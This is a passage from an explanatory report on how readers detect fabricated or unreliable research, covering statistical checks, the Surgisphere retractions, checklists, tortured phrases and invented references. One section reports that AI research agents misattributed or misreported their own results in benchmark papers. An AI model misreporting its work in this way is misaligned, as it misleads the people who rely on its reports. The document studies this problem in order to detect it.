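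Both researchers resigned after their institutions began investigations. Simonsohn calls the cases fraud in his draft, but "suspected fraud" in the abstract of the published version, *Just Post It*. He also mentions a third case, in which he was almost certain of fraud but could not settle the question without raw data.

### Last digits and first digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is often close to random. If a laboratory instrument records 500 values such as 347.2 and 351.8, each final digit should appear about 50 times, give or take 7. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits over others. *Misconduct Detection* (Brookes, 2025) describes how to count the final digits in a spreadsheet and test whether they are evenly spread. Another check uses the last two digits, which should match (00, 11, 22 and so on) in 10% of values.

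Rounding at an earlier stage can also produce uneven digits. To limit false alarms, Brookes applies the test only to sets of more than 500 values and ignores p-values above .001. Few published tables are that large, and digit tests did no better than chance on the invented Stroop data that Hartgerink and colleagues collected.

In some data, evenly distributed digits are a warning sign. Smeesters and colleagues reported how much people would pay for two T-shirts. Real shoppers favor round prices, and in every comparison study that Simonsohn found, multiples of $5 were more common than the 20% expected from random numbers. In the suspect data, they made up only about 20%. These data would have passed a standard last-digit test, which expects digits to be evenly distributed. Across participants, the prices for the two nearly identical shirts also had a correlation of −.67, whereas Simonsohn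 found +.80 when he asked new participants about the same shirts.

According to Benford's law, in many large collections of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This happens when the numbers are spread over several powers of ten, as city populations are. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage takes longer to grow from 100 to 200, a 100% increase, than from 900 to 1,000, an 11% increase.

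Most research data cover too narrow a range for Benford's law to apply. Almost every adult's height in centimetres begins with 1, and ratings from 1 to 7 cannot begin with 8 or 9. Genuine data like these will fail a Benford test, so a failure is not evidence of fabrication unless the reader has good reason to expect the law to hold.

### Copied rows and repeated noise

Copying data is easier than inventing it, and it leaves a different trace in the form of repeated entries. Suppose two patients in a spreadsheet have identical entries in six columns, and any two patients have a 1 in 20 chance of matching in each column. If the columns were independent, the chance of a complete match would be 1 in 64 million. A trial of 89 patients contains 3,916 possible pairs, so the chance of at least one such match is about 1 in 16,000. Related columns, such as height and weight, would make a match less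 surprising, but a block of several repeated rows is very hard to explain by chance.

Fabricators can hide copied blocks by changing a few values or shuffling the rows. Carlisle coloured cells by value, plotted each column in its original order and sometimes compared only the digits after the decimal point. One spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and he found its many copied segments only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight, after *Anaesthesia* had published the trial. In another case, three trials by the same authors shared some participants, whose details, such as age or weight, had been altered. Carlisle noticed this only when he reviewed the three spreadsheets together.

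Sometimes a simple list is enough to reveal suspicious repetition. The blog Data Colada shows people's estimates of coin sizes from two supposedly separate experiments, one with 25 people and the other with 24. When the estimates are sorted by size, the two lists are almost identical.

Graphs can contain the same kind of repetition. In 2002, physicists noticed identical noise in graphs that Jan Hendrik Schön, a researcher at Bell Labs, had presented as different experiments. A reader can spot such a match without knowing any physics. Two experiments may produce the same smooth curve, but the small random wobbles around it should differ. Even if each wobble could only go up or down, the chance of 30 in a row matching would be about one in a billion. Mixing up two files could explain one repeated graph, but not a series of them. A committee appointed by Bell Labs found that Schön had committed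 misconduct, and the company fired him.

### Duplicated images

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, looked for repeated pictures in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. All the papers mentioned Western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. Working by eye, the team found duplicated images that supposedly showed different experiments in 782 papers, or 3.8%. They sorted these papers into three groups:

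| Type of duplication | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same picture used twice, unchanged | 230 | 29.4% |
| Overlapping pictures, with one shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 45.5% |
| Pictures with parts copied or altered | 196 | 25.1% |

An unchanged duplicate is the most likely to be an honest mistake, because an author can easily insert the wrong file. The other types usually require deliberate steps. Brookes regards rotation by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees as especially suspicious. Repetition across papers also increases suspicion. When Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 other papers by flagged papers' first and last authors, 11.1% had duplicated images, about three times the overall rate.

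The 3.8% includes honest mistakes and leaves out both the duplicates that the team missed and all fabrication that involved no copied picture, so it is not an estimate of how many papers contain fabricated data. The rate also varies greatly between fields and journals. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40% of animal studies of one type of brain haemorrhage.

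Software can now compare a paper's images with each other and with millions of published ones, but Brookes warns that a person must check every match. Common false alarms include an enlarged detail beside the original picture, an earlier version of the same paper, and images that many researchers legitimately take from a shared database. The software can also miss problems. Brookes describes a journal that dismissed allegations because its software found nothing, although commenters on PubPeer had documented widespread problems.

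### When only the paper is available

Most of these checks work better with more data, and a paper contains very little. The typical spreadsheet in Carlisle's study of submissions to *Anaesthesia* had about 4,600 cells, while a typical paper gives means and standard deviations for only five baseline measures. That helps to explain why he found false data, which included unintentional errors, in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets but only 2% of those without. He classed 40 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (26%) as "zombies", meaning that their false data would have justified retraction, but only 3 of the 373 without (1%).

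The baseline method would have missed most of the false data. Carlisle found false data in 73 trials, but only 12 of them were among the 25 trials with a combined p-value below .01. As a test for false data, a cutoff of .01 had a detection rate of 16%, a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy, because Carlisle often requested a trial's spreadsheet because its p-value was low, and then found the problem in the spreadsheet. After he adjusted for which trials had spreadsheets, the baseline p-value did not predict false data.

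*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 of the same submissions. The journal had patient data for all 35 trials that it had judged bad enough to retract. These trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but Bramley and colleagues found no other reliable way to tell them apart from the rest. The study doesn't independently confirm Carlisle's judgements, because its labels came from the journal's original investigations.

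Finding nothing wrong in the paper alone is therefore very weak evidence that the data are real. If 44 of 100 trials contain false data and a reader can detect it in only two of them from the text, then 42 of the 98 that pass still contain false data. Passing lowers the probability only from 44% to 43%. The share with false data is probably lower in trials generally, given how Carlisle chose which spreadsheets to request, but a check that misses nearly all false data will barely change the odds at any base rate.

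The obvious remedy is to ask for the data, but 84% of the manuscripts Bramley and colleagues examined included no offer to share it.

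## Checking whether a paper agrees with itself and with what is feasible

When authors won't share their data, a reader can still check a paper's statements against each other and against public facts about where and when the study took place. These checks cover words, dates and head counts as well as the averages that the arithmetic tests examine.

### A reading procedure

Suppose a paper describes a trial of a treatment for nerve pain at one hospital. According to the abstract, 120 patients took part and their pain fell by half over 12 months. A reader could work through the paper in this order:

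1. Compare the abstract with the tables. If the average pain score fell from 6.0 to 3.6, pain fell by 40%, which is less than half.
2. Follow the patients from recruitment to analysis. If the hospital assessed 150 people, excluded 30 and put 60 in each group, and 13 later dropped out, then 107 remained. A results table with 112 patients needs an explanation.
3. Check percentages against counts. If 33 of 55 patients improved, the text should say 60%.
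4. Ask whether the method could produce the result. Patients who filled in a questionnaire once a month can't supply a graph of daily pain.
5. Check the dates. If the last patient joined in June 2023, the authors couldn't have had full 12-month results before June 2024. Ethics approval should come before the first patient joins. So should registration, in which researchers enter the plan of a trial in a public database. The reader can then compare the planned sample size and main outcome with those in the paper.
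6. Estimate the work. Recruiting 120 patients in six months means about one every working day, so the reader should look up how common the condition is and how many people the hospital serves. If each patient had three two-hour assessments, these took 720 hours, or about 18 full weeks for one person. A paper with two authors and no acknowledgements should explain who did them.

Many mismatches have innocent explanations. Trials often analyse everyone who joined, including dropouts, so a table with all 120 patients would be fine. A specialist clinic may see far more cases of a rare condition than expected for the size of its local population.

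The last two steps use facts from outside the paper, so they are the hardest for a fabricator to pass. Someone who invents a trial can make its abstract match its tables, but can't change how many people in a city were ill that month.

### The Surgisphere papers

In 2020 a little-known Chicago company called Surgisphere supplied the data for several studies of Covid-19 treatments. It said its database automatically collected patient records from hospitals around the world.

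One of these studies was a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, about the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. It covered patients on ventilators up to 1 March 2020, and three of those who had received ivermectin were in African hospitals. Chaccour, Brew and García-Basteiro (2020) report in *Ivermectin and COVID-19* that all of Africa had only two confirmed COVID-19 cases by that date. They emailed the preprint's authors, whose answers did not resolve the problem. The authors replaced the preprint with a new version in April, but its text didn't match one of its graphs. Campaigners in Peru still cited it in a successful push for the government to recommend ivermectin, and Bolivian health authorities later distributed 350,000 doses in one city.

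On 22 May *The Lancet* published a much larger Surgisphere study, of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were at least a third more likely to die, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial, and the British regulator asked for similar pauses.

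The first doubts were about the study's method. On 24 May, Watson (2020), a statistician at a tropical medicine research unit in Thailand, argued on a statistics blog that doctors tend to give an unproven drug to their sickest patients. The study had adjusted for this with only two crude measures of severity. It also hadn't tested whether higher doses went with more deaths, as they should if the drug was responsible. These faults were not evidence of fabrication, because honest studies often have similar ones.

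A day later, Watson listed what was missing. The paper had four authors, where he would have expected 50 to 100. They named no hospitals or countries, thanked nobody, declared the work exempt from ethics review, and refused to share the data. The results were also strangely uniform. Between 9.4% and 10% of patients smoked on almost every continent, and between 40.2% and 40.8% took antiviral drugs on five of the six.

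One reader of the blog suggested an innocent explanation, that the authors might have selected patients to make the continents comparable and then printed the results as raw data. Another reader checked this against the patient counts. The paper described 98,262 patients, excluded 2,230 for unrelated reasons and analysed the remaining 96,032, so a selection step could not have removed anyone.

Other readers looked at Australia, where the paper reported 73 deaths in five hospitals. One pointed out that the whole country had recorded only 61 deaths by 14 April, the last day for including new patients. Another objected that patients diagnosed by then could have died up to a week later. But the national total on 21 April was still only 71, or 67 according to the Johns Hopkins University figures cited in *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial*, an article from RACGP,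 the Australian college of family doctors. Reporting delays could explain a gap that small, but it was harder to explain how five hospitals could have had nearly all the country's deaths when those in New South Wales alone were spread over 13 hospitals and two nursing homes.

On 28 May Watson and other researchers published an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020), that raised ten objections. They calculated that about 25% of Africa's Covid-19 cases and 40% of its deaths would have had to occur in hospitals with Surgisphere's sophisticated electronic records. The average dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 mg a day above the American recommendation, although two-thirds of the data came from North America. The estimates for Australia were so precise that they would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported.

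Surgisphere replied that it had counted an Asian hospital as Australian. *The Lancet* issued a correction, in which it also said that the uniform table came from an early analysis of matched patients, much as the blog reader had guessed. Watson objected in The BMJ's *Covid-19* that this dealt with only one of the ten concerns.

The corrected data contained 63 Australian patients instead of 609, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all the patients. In StatsChat's *Chloroquine, yet again* (2020), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why Australia was still the best place to check the data. It had a small outbreak and most of its people live in a few cities, so a handful of phone calls could cover the hospitals that must have taken part. This made the Australian data the only part of the database that outsiders could check almost completely. Reporters from the *Guardian* called seven hospitals, and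 all said they had never heard of Surgisphere.

Middleton (2020), in *Week in review*, quotes the reporters' finding that several of the company's employees had little or no background in data or science.

Two weeks after publication, the three authors who did not work for Surgisphere retracted the *Lancet* paper. They had arranged an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients (Haunschild and Bornmann, 2021, *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*). A second Surgisphere paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was also retracted by its authors. The WHO had already resumed its trial. The retractions showed that nobody could verify the data, but they did not prove that somebody had invented them.

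This case was unusually favourable for outsiders because governments were publishing daily counts of what the paper claimed to measure. Haunschild and Bornmann also studied tweets about a retracted paper on face masks. Its authors had overlooked the limit below which their laboratory test could not reliably measure the virus, a mistake that created no contradiction a non-specialist could see. Among thousands of tweets, only one used the term "limit of detection" before the retraction, and it was posted the evening before.

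### Missing information

The paper printed the figure of 73 Australian deaths, so any reader could compare it with another number. It also left out the hospital names, but nothing in the text drew attention to that. To notice an omission, a reader must already know what such a paper normally contains, as Watson did from working on clinical trials. An outsider can partly make up for lacking that knowledge by reading two or three similar papers and listing what they all report. Language models also have trouble noticing omissions.

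Authors can also treat missing information as data. One of the blog's readers found an example in the *Lancet* paper. If a patient's record did not mention a characteristic, the authors assumed that the patient didn't have it. They therefore counted patients with no smoking record as non-smokers, which made the table look complete. Some hospitals record smoking more carefully than others, so this rule should have made the smoking rates vary more between continents, which makes their similarity even harder to explain.

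An omission is usually weak evidence of fabrication, because honest authors leave things out too, often including any offer to share their data.

### Checklists

Systematic reviewers use checklists to make these comparisons routine. A few bad trials can change a review's conclusion. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 847 reviews that had included retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the pooled analyses and reversed its direction in about 8%.

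Andrew Grey and colleagues published the REAPPRAISED checklist in *Nature* in 2020 to assess whether a publication is reliable before anyone asks whether its authors committed misconduct. Its 11 categories, one for each letter of the name, include ethics, authorship, the authors' productivity, plagiarism, images, statistics and duplicated data.

Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, proposed a shorter list for trials. TRACT has 19 items in seven domains: governance, the author group, the plausibility of the treatment, the timeframe, dropout rates, the groups' characteristics at the start, and outcomes. *Critical commentary on "Effect of levothyroxine on miscarriage"* applies TRACT to a single trial and describes the scoring. Reviewers rate each item as no concern, "some concern/no information" or major concern,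 and the number of domains with concerns determines whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The middle rating ensures that reviewers record missing information, but it doesn't distinguish missing information from mild concern.

Reviewers use different pass marks. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* set a threshold score of 8 and called it arbitrary. The checklist can also be very strict. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, all 14 trials assessed with TRACT failed, often because they were registered late or not at all. None of these trials had shared patient data, so they may have been worse than average. But a checklist that fails every trial in a group can't help a reader tell fabricated trials from careless ones.

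Wilkinson and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR with the help of a large international group, starting from 76 possible checks. They dropped some after trying the checks on 50 existing reviews, and then asked more than 130 experts and potential users to score the other 69. A check stayed in if at least 80% of them rated its usefulness at 7 or more out of 9. Of the 29 that met this standard, 21 survived a final round of meetings and votes:

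| Domain | Checks |
|---|---|
| Retractions and other notices after publication | 3 |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 |
| Text and figures | 2 |
| Results | 11 |

A "yes" to a check means there may be a problem. The reviewer then judges each domain as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and the overall verdict should normally be at least as bad as the worst domain. There is no formula for turning answers into judgements. One "yes" may be enough for serious concerns, as with a retraction, or may matter little. Reviewers should leave out trials with serious concerns and test whether including those with some concerns changes the result.

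Without a formula, reviewers can allow for innocent explanations, but two people can also disagree about the same trial. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two reviewers, preferably including at least one who knows the subject, work separately and then agree on a verdict. Forty people tried a draft, typically taking 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their own judgements were reasonable. That is encouraging about ease of use, but it doesn't measure whether different users reach the same verdict or whether the verdicts are right.

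### Where the numbers came from

A paper can pass all these checks and still mislabel real numbers. If an author copies a result from the wrong experiment into both the abstract and the table, the two will agree. The result will also pass the arithmetic tests if both experiments had the same number of participants.

Research by AI agents offers a rare chance to see how often this happens, because the files an agent leaves behind show what it did. An agent is a language model that can carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. Another model had judged the papers and passed only 21 on integrity. It mostly flagged mismatches between the paper and the work, such as a claim of ten repeated runs when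 the files showed nine. It almost never found overt cheating, such as a result typed directly into the code.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's files:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Matches the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| Appears in the files only as something else | 47 |
| Does not appear in the files as a result | 6 |
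| Is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper presented a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited the agent's new method with a score from the method it was meant to beat. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way, and concluded that agents in this benchmark mostly misreport real results instead of inventing them.

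The count alone doesn't establish that, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the team slightly altered the reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of them still matched something. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched something by coincidence. The stronger evidence is that many of the mismatched numbers came from closely related results, such as another version of the same experiment. Only a few matched something irrelevant, such as a timer reading.

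For the same reason, searching the files for a number is a poor test of where it came from. The team's program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label attached to it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values, and certifies the number only if the reported value fits better than all ten. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly reported. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same extracts as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the correctly reported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

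Because the program is cautious, it certified only about a third of the correctly reported numbers. Most of the numbers it could not certify were correct, so treating them all as false would have produced more wrong accusations than right ones. Two members of the research team made the labels, which cover a single benchmark, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The method also needs the complete files behind a paper, which these agents had to submit but human authors rarely provide.

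## Checking the wording and the references

A reader can check a paper's wording and references without any of the files behind it. Odd wording can show that software wrote or rewrote the text. The reader can also look up the cited documents and compare them with what the paper says about them.

### Tortured phrases

Technical fields rely on fixed terms. A "random forest" is a statistical method, and nobody who uses it would call it an "arbitrary timberland". Tortured phrases like this arise because simple paraphrasing software replaces words one at a time. Some authors use it to disguise copied passages, since plagiarism checkers look for matching runs of words. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, coined the term and listed examples from published papers:

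| Phrase in print | Expected term |
|---|---|
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| haze figuring | cloud computing |
| arbitrary timberland | random forest |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| credulous Bayes | naïve Bayes |
| leftover vitality | remaining energy |

Translating a text into another language and back can have the same effect. The Taipei Times (2024) gives the example of "lactose intolerance" becoming "lactose bigotry".

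*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) rejects the idea that these phrases simply come from people writing in a second language, and Cabanac and colleagues point out that people who use these phrases often cite papers that use the standard term. This is convincing for "arbitrary timberland", but less so for milder cases such as "enormous information", which may be a mangled form of "big data" or just ordinary English.

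Nick Wise, an engineer at the University of Cambridge who investigates papers in his spare time, told Singh Chawla (2023) that he began by typing "heat transfer" into an online paraphrasing tool. It returned "warmth move", and he searched published papers for that phrase. A paper with one tortured phrase probably had more, and each gave him a new term to search for. By mid-2023 his work had led one publisher to retract about 850 papers, most of them from conferences.

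Wise found this easier in his own field, where he knew the correct terms. An outsider can take the terms from a textbook's index and run them through a paraphrasing tool. An outsider can also work backwards from a suspicious phrase, because the paper may still contain the original abbreviation, such as DNN after "profound neural organization", and the works it cites may have the standard term in their titles.

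Wording can also lead to other evidence. When Cabanac and colleagues searched for 30 tortured phrases in May 2021, the journal with the most matches was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They then checked the dates printed on 1,078 of its articles, which, like the phrase search, required no knowledge of microprocessors. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. In one block of 30 articles, the submission, revision and acceptance dates all matched to within a day, although the articles came from three special issues and the regular section.

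Cabanac's website, the Problematic Paper Screener, automates the search and goes through about 130 million publications every week, as Cabanac explains in *Problematic Paper Screener*, an article for The Conversation. Its list of search terms, *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, has 6,545 entries. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a query can look for several words close together instead of an exact phrase, so a search for "flag to clamor" could also find "flag to background clamor".

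The screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* lists only articles with at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one. These make up 3% of the articles with any match, so its operators evidently consider a single mild match very weak evidence. A person then checks the flagged articles. This is necessary partly because articles about tortured phrases also contain them, and *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* predicts that the screener will flag it too. Cabanac credits the screener with a part in more than 1,000 retractions.

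An obvious tortured phrase is strong evidence that someone ran text through software, but weaker evidence that anyone invented data. Cabanac and colleagues believe that some authors used rewritten text to pad their manuscripts, and a padded paper could still report a real experiment. A tortured phrase in the introduction may only show that the authors copied some background, but one in the results suggests that they copied the description of their own findings, which is much harder to explain innocently.

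### SCIgen

SCIgen is a program that writes meaningless computer science papers. It fills sentence templates with random technical terms, so the sentences are grammatical but the paper has no argument. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created it in 2005 to show that many conferences accepted papers without proper review. Others have since used it to add publications or citations to their records.

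An outsider can test for this kind of plausible nonsense by looking up the paper's main term and checking whether the method, results and conclusion are all about that thing. The templates also produce a characteristic vocabulary. Cyril Labbé, who detects SCIgen papers by searching for that vocabulary, told Nature that the papers are quite easy to spot.

Many SCIgen papers still reached print. Publishers withdrew more than 120 in 2014, and a later search, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, identified 243 from 19 publishers. About one in six of the papers its detector flagged was a false alarm. The study estimated that SCIgen had produced 75 of every million papers in computing. Publishers had retracted 12 of the 243 and quietly removed another 34. They still offered the other 197 without warning, and sometimes charged for them.

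### A classifier for paper mill abstracts

A person can see what is wrong with a tortured phrase by reading it. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in *The BMJ* in 2026, instead used a model that learned its own signals. The researchers suspected that paper mills reuse templates for titles and abstracts, so they trained the model to recognise text resembling that of known mill papers.

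They started with BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. They collected 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper mill products and the same number of presumably genuine papers, called controls. They used 70% of these papers for training, 17.5% for tuning and the rest for testing. Because BERT can process only a short text at once, they split each title and abstract into sentences and gave each sentence the label of its paper. For a new paper, the model estimates how likely each sentence is to come from a mill and averages these estimates.

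The researchers also tested the model on suspected mill papers that image investigators had listed, along with new controls:

| Test set | Mill papers flagged | Controls flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4%) | 91% |
| Investigators' list | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (1%) | 93% |

These rates give likelihood ratios of about 20 and 100, far higher than those of most other checks. The model also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers that earlier studies had listed for problems with cell lines or genetic sequences, although it had no information about those problems.

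When the team ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, it flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. These figures include false alarms and omit mill papers that the model missed, so they are not estimates of how many papers came from mills. The researchers calculate that if 10% of the papers came from mills, about 30% of the flagged papers would be false alarms.

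The main objection is that the researchers did not choose the controls at random, because they wanted to avoid including undetected mill papers. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prestigious journals. The rest were 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 papers by Chinese researchers in the same four journals. The model may therefore have learned partly to distinguish ordinary papers from outstanding ones. The controls in the second test came from similar sources, so its 1% false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out. The researchers accept that their choice of controls is open to criticism.

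The model flagged only 2% of the American papers, so its false-alarm rate for ordinary ones can't be much higher than that.

No such limit exists for China, where the model flagged 36% of cancer papers. Chinese authors wrote many of the mill papers but few of the controls, so the model could have learned to associate the way some Chinese scientists write English with fraud. The researchers acknowledge this risk but argue that it is small, because the model wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls, and because Chinese authors wrote 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of all the test papers. That difference does not suggest that the model flags Chinese authors' papers too readily.

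Neither reason is strong. Few of the controls were Chinese, so a low overall false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the model wrongly flags papers by Chinese authors. The comparison with 47% is also misleading, because only mill papers can be missed, and they were half of the test papers. If almost none of the controls were Chinese, about 94% of the mill papers were, which would mean the model missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others. A better test would use a large set of verified, ordinary Chinese papers, which the researchers recommend assembling.

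The model's flags also come without reasons, so an author can't answer them and an editor can't check them directly. Three journals are trying the model on submissions, and people make all the final decisions. The team has kept it private so that paper mills can't test their papers against it, which means most readers can't use it either.

### What fluent AI writing changes

All these wording signals depend on clumsy or repetitive text, which is becoming easier to avoid. Wise told Singh Chawla that paraphrasing software had mostly stopped producing tortured phrases even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He said that with ChatGPT, authors no longer need to paraphrase at all. The share of cancer papers that the BMJ model flagged peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that mills may have switched to new templates written by AI, that publishers may have fought back, or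 that the database may be missing some recent papers.

Chatbots can leave their own traces, such as a remark to the user that the author forgot to delete. The Problematic Paper Screener searches for these traces, but a careful fabricator will remove them. Honest researchers also use chatbots to improve their English. If paper mills and honest authors use the same model equally often, words typical of that model will be equally common in both groups, so their likelihood ratio will be 1.

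Checking references remains useful however well a paper is written. An invented reference may have a believable title and journal, but a reader can look up the pages it cites and see whether the article is there. Language models have made the simplest of these checks more productive, because they sometimes invent references for authors who didn't mean to deceive anyone.

### Does the cited work exist?

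A reader can check a reference in four steps:

1. Search for the exact title in quotation marks.
2. Open the DOI, the permanent link that most journal articles have, and see whether it leads to the same work.
3. Compare the authors, journal, year and page numbers.
4. If the work doesn't turn up, look in the issue of the journal where it should be.

Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, used the last step when a colleague couldn't find two references from a paper on bowel surgery. In Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, she describes finding completely different articles in the cited journal issues.

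The third step catches references that are only partly invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes one with a real title and the correct conference. All four listed authors were wrong, and no paper in the conference volume began on the page given. A well-known name doesn't show that a reference is genuine either. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that real researchers named in invented references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references.

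A reference may be real even if a search fails to find it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) separates references that have broken links or that software has probably misread from those for which a search finds nothing similar. Databases miss some genuine works, especially reports and articles in languages other than English. The computing education audit began with 464 candidates, and a deliberately cautious manual check confirmed only 30 as invented.

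### How common invented references have become

Two large audits show steep growth in fabricated references but disagree greatly about the total. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises one, published in *The Lancet*, that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers affected rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

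Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references from three preprint sites and PubMed Central, the archive of biomedical articles that the *Lancet* audit also used. They searched for each title in large databases and counted those they couldn't find. Some genuine titles also fail such a search, so the team treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as ordinary error and the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025 the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references across all four collections for 2025.

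Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references for August 2025 in PubMed Central alone. That is twice as many in one month as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could count. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated only if that identifier pointed to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere. It therefore missed any invented reference without an identifier, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method could include these references, but it would also count genuine references as invented if authors had begun to cite more works that databases don't cover.

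Conferences have found many cases too. ICLR, a leading AI conference, rejected 647 submissions for its 2026 meeting because of fabricated references, according to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026). Badalova and Mayr report that ACL, a conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. At the main conference on computing education, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

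Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by 0.1. This pattern suggests that authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. The experiment may therefore still be real, but any claim that depends on an invented reference has no support, because the authors didn't read the source.

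An invented reference is also a sign of wider carelessness. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, often for other reasons, had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. Journals do little to remove them. Zhao and colleagues matched 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references to their published versions, and estimated that 85% of the invented references were still there.

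### How well software finds them

Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33, from wrong authors to works they couldn't trace.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 2.0 |
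| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 1.9 |

HalRef did no better than chance, although its developer designed it for a particular style of conference paper. The test was small, but false alarms were common with every tool. Many arose because the software misread the reference list or because its databases didn't include the cited work.

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test with 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references, for example by replacing a key word in the title, adding or removing authors, changing the journal or year, or making up a DOI. The other 467 fakes came from real manuscripts.

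The team compared several language models from around the beginning of 2026, the commercial service GPTZero, and a system of its own:

| System | Altered set: detection | Altered set: false alarms | Real manuscripts: detection | Real manuscripts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
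| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the altered set and the set from real manuscripts give consistent results, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both. GPT-5.2's false alarms don't support this. It wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the altered set but 1,379 of the 2,889 from real manuscripts. The altered set used clean entries from bibliographic databases, while references in manuscripts are often incomplete or untidy. A model that looks reliable on tidy references may therefore reject nearly half of the genuine ones in real manuscripts.

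CiteAudit found that some commercial models didn't always search for a reference, even when told to. A model that doesn't search can judge only whether a reference looks familiar or plausible, and a good fabrication is designed to look that way. CiteAudit's own system searches the web and then scholarly sites, and a separate model compares each part of the reference with the search results. All the models tested now have stronger successors, but newer models will still need to look up works they haven't seen.

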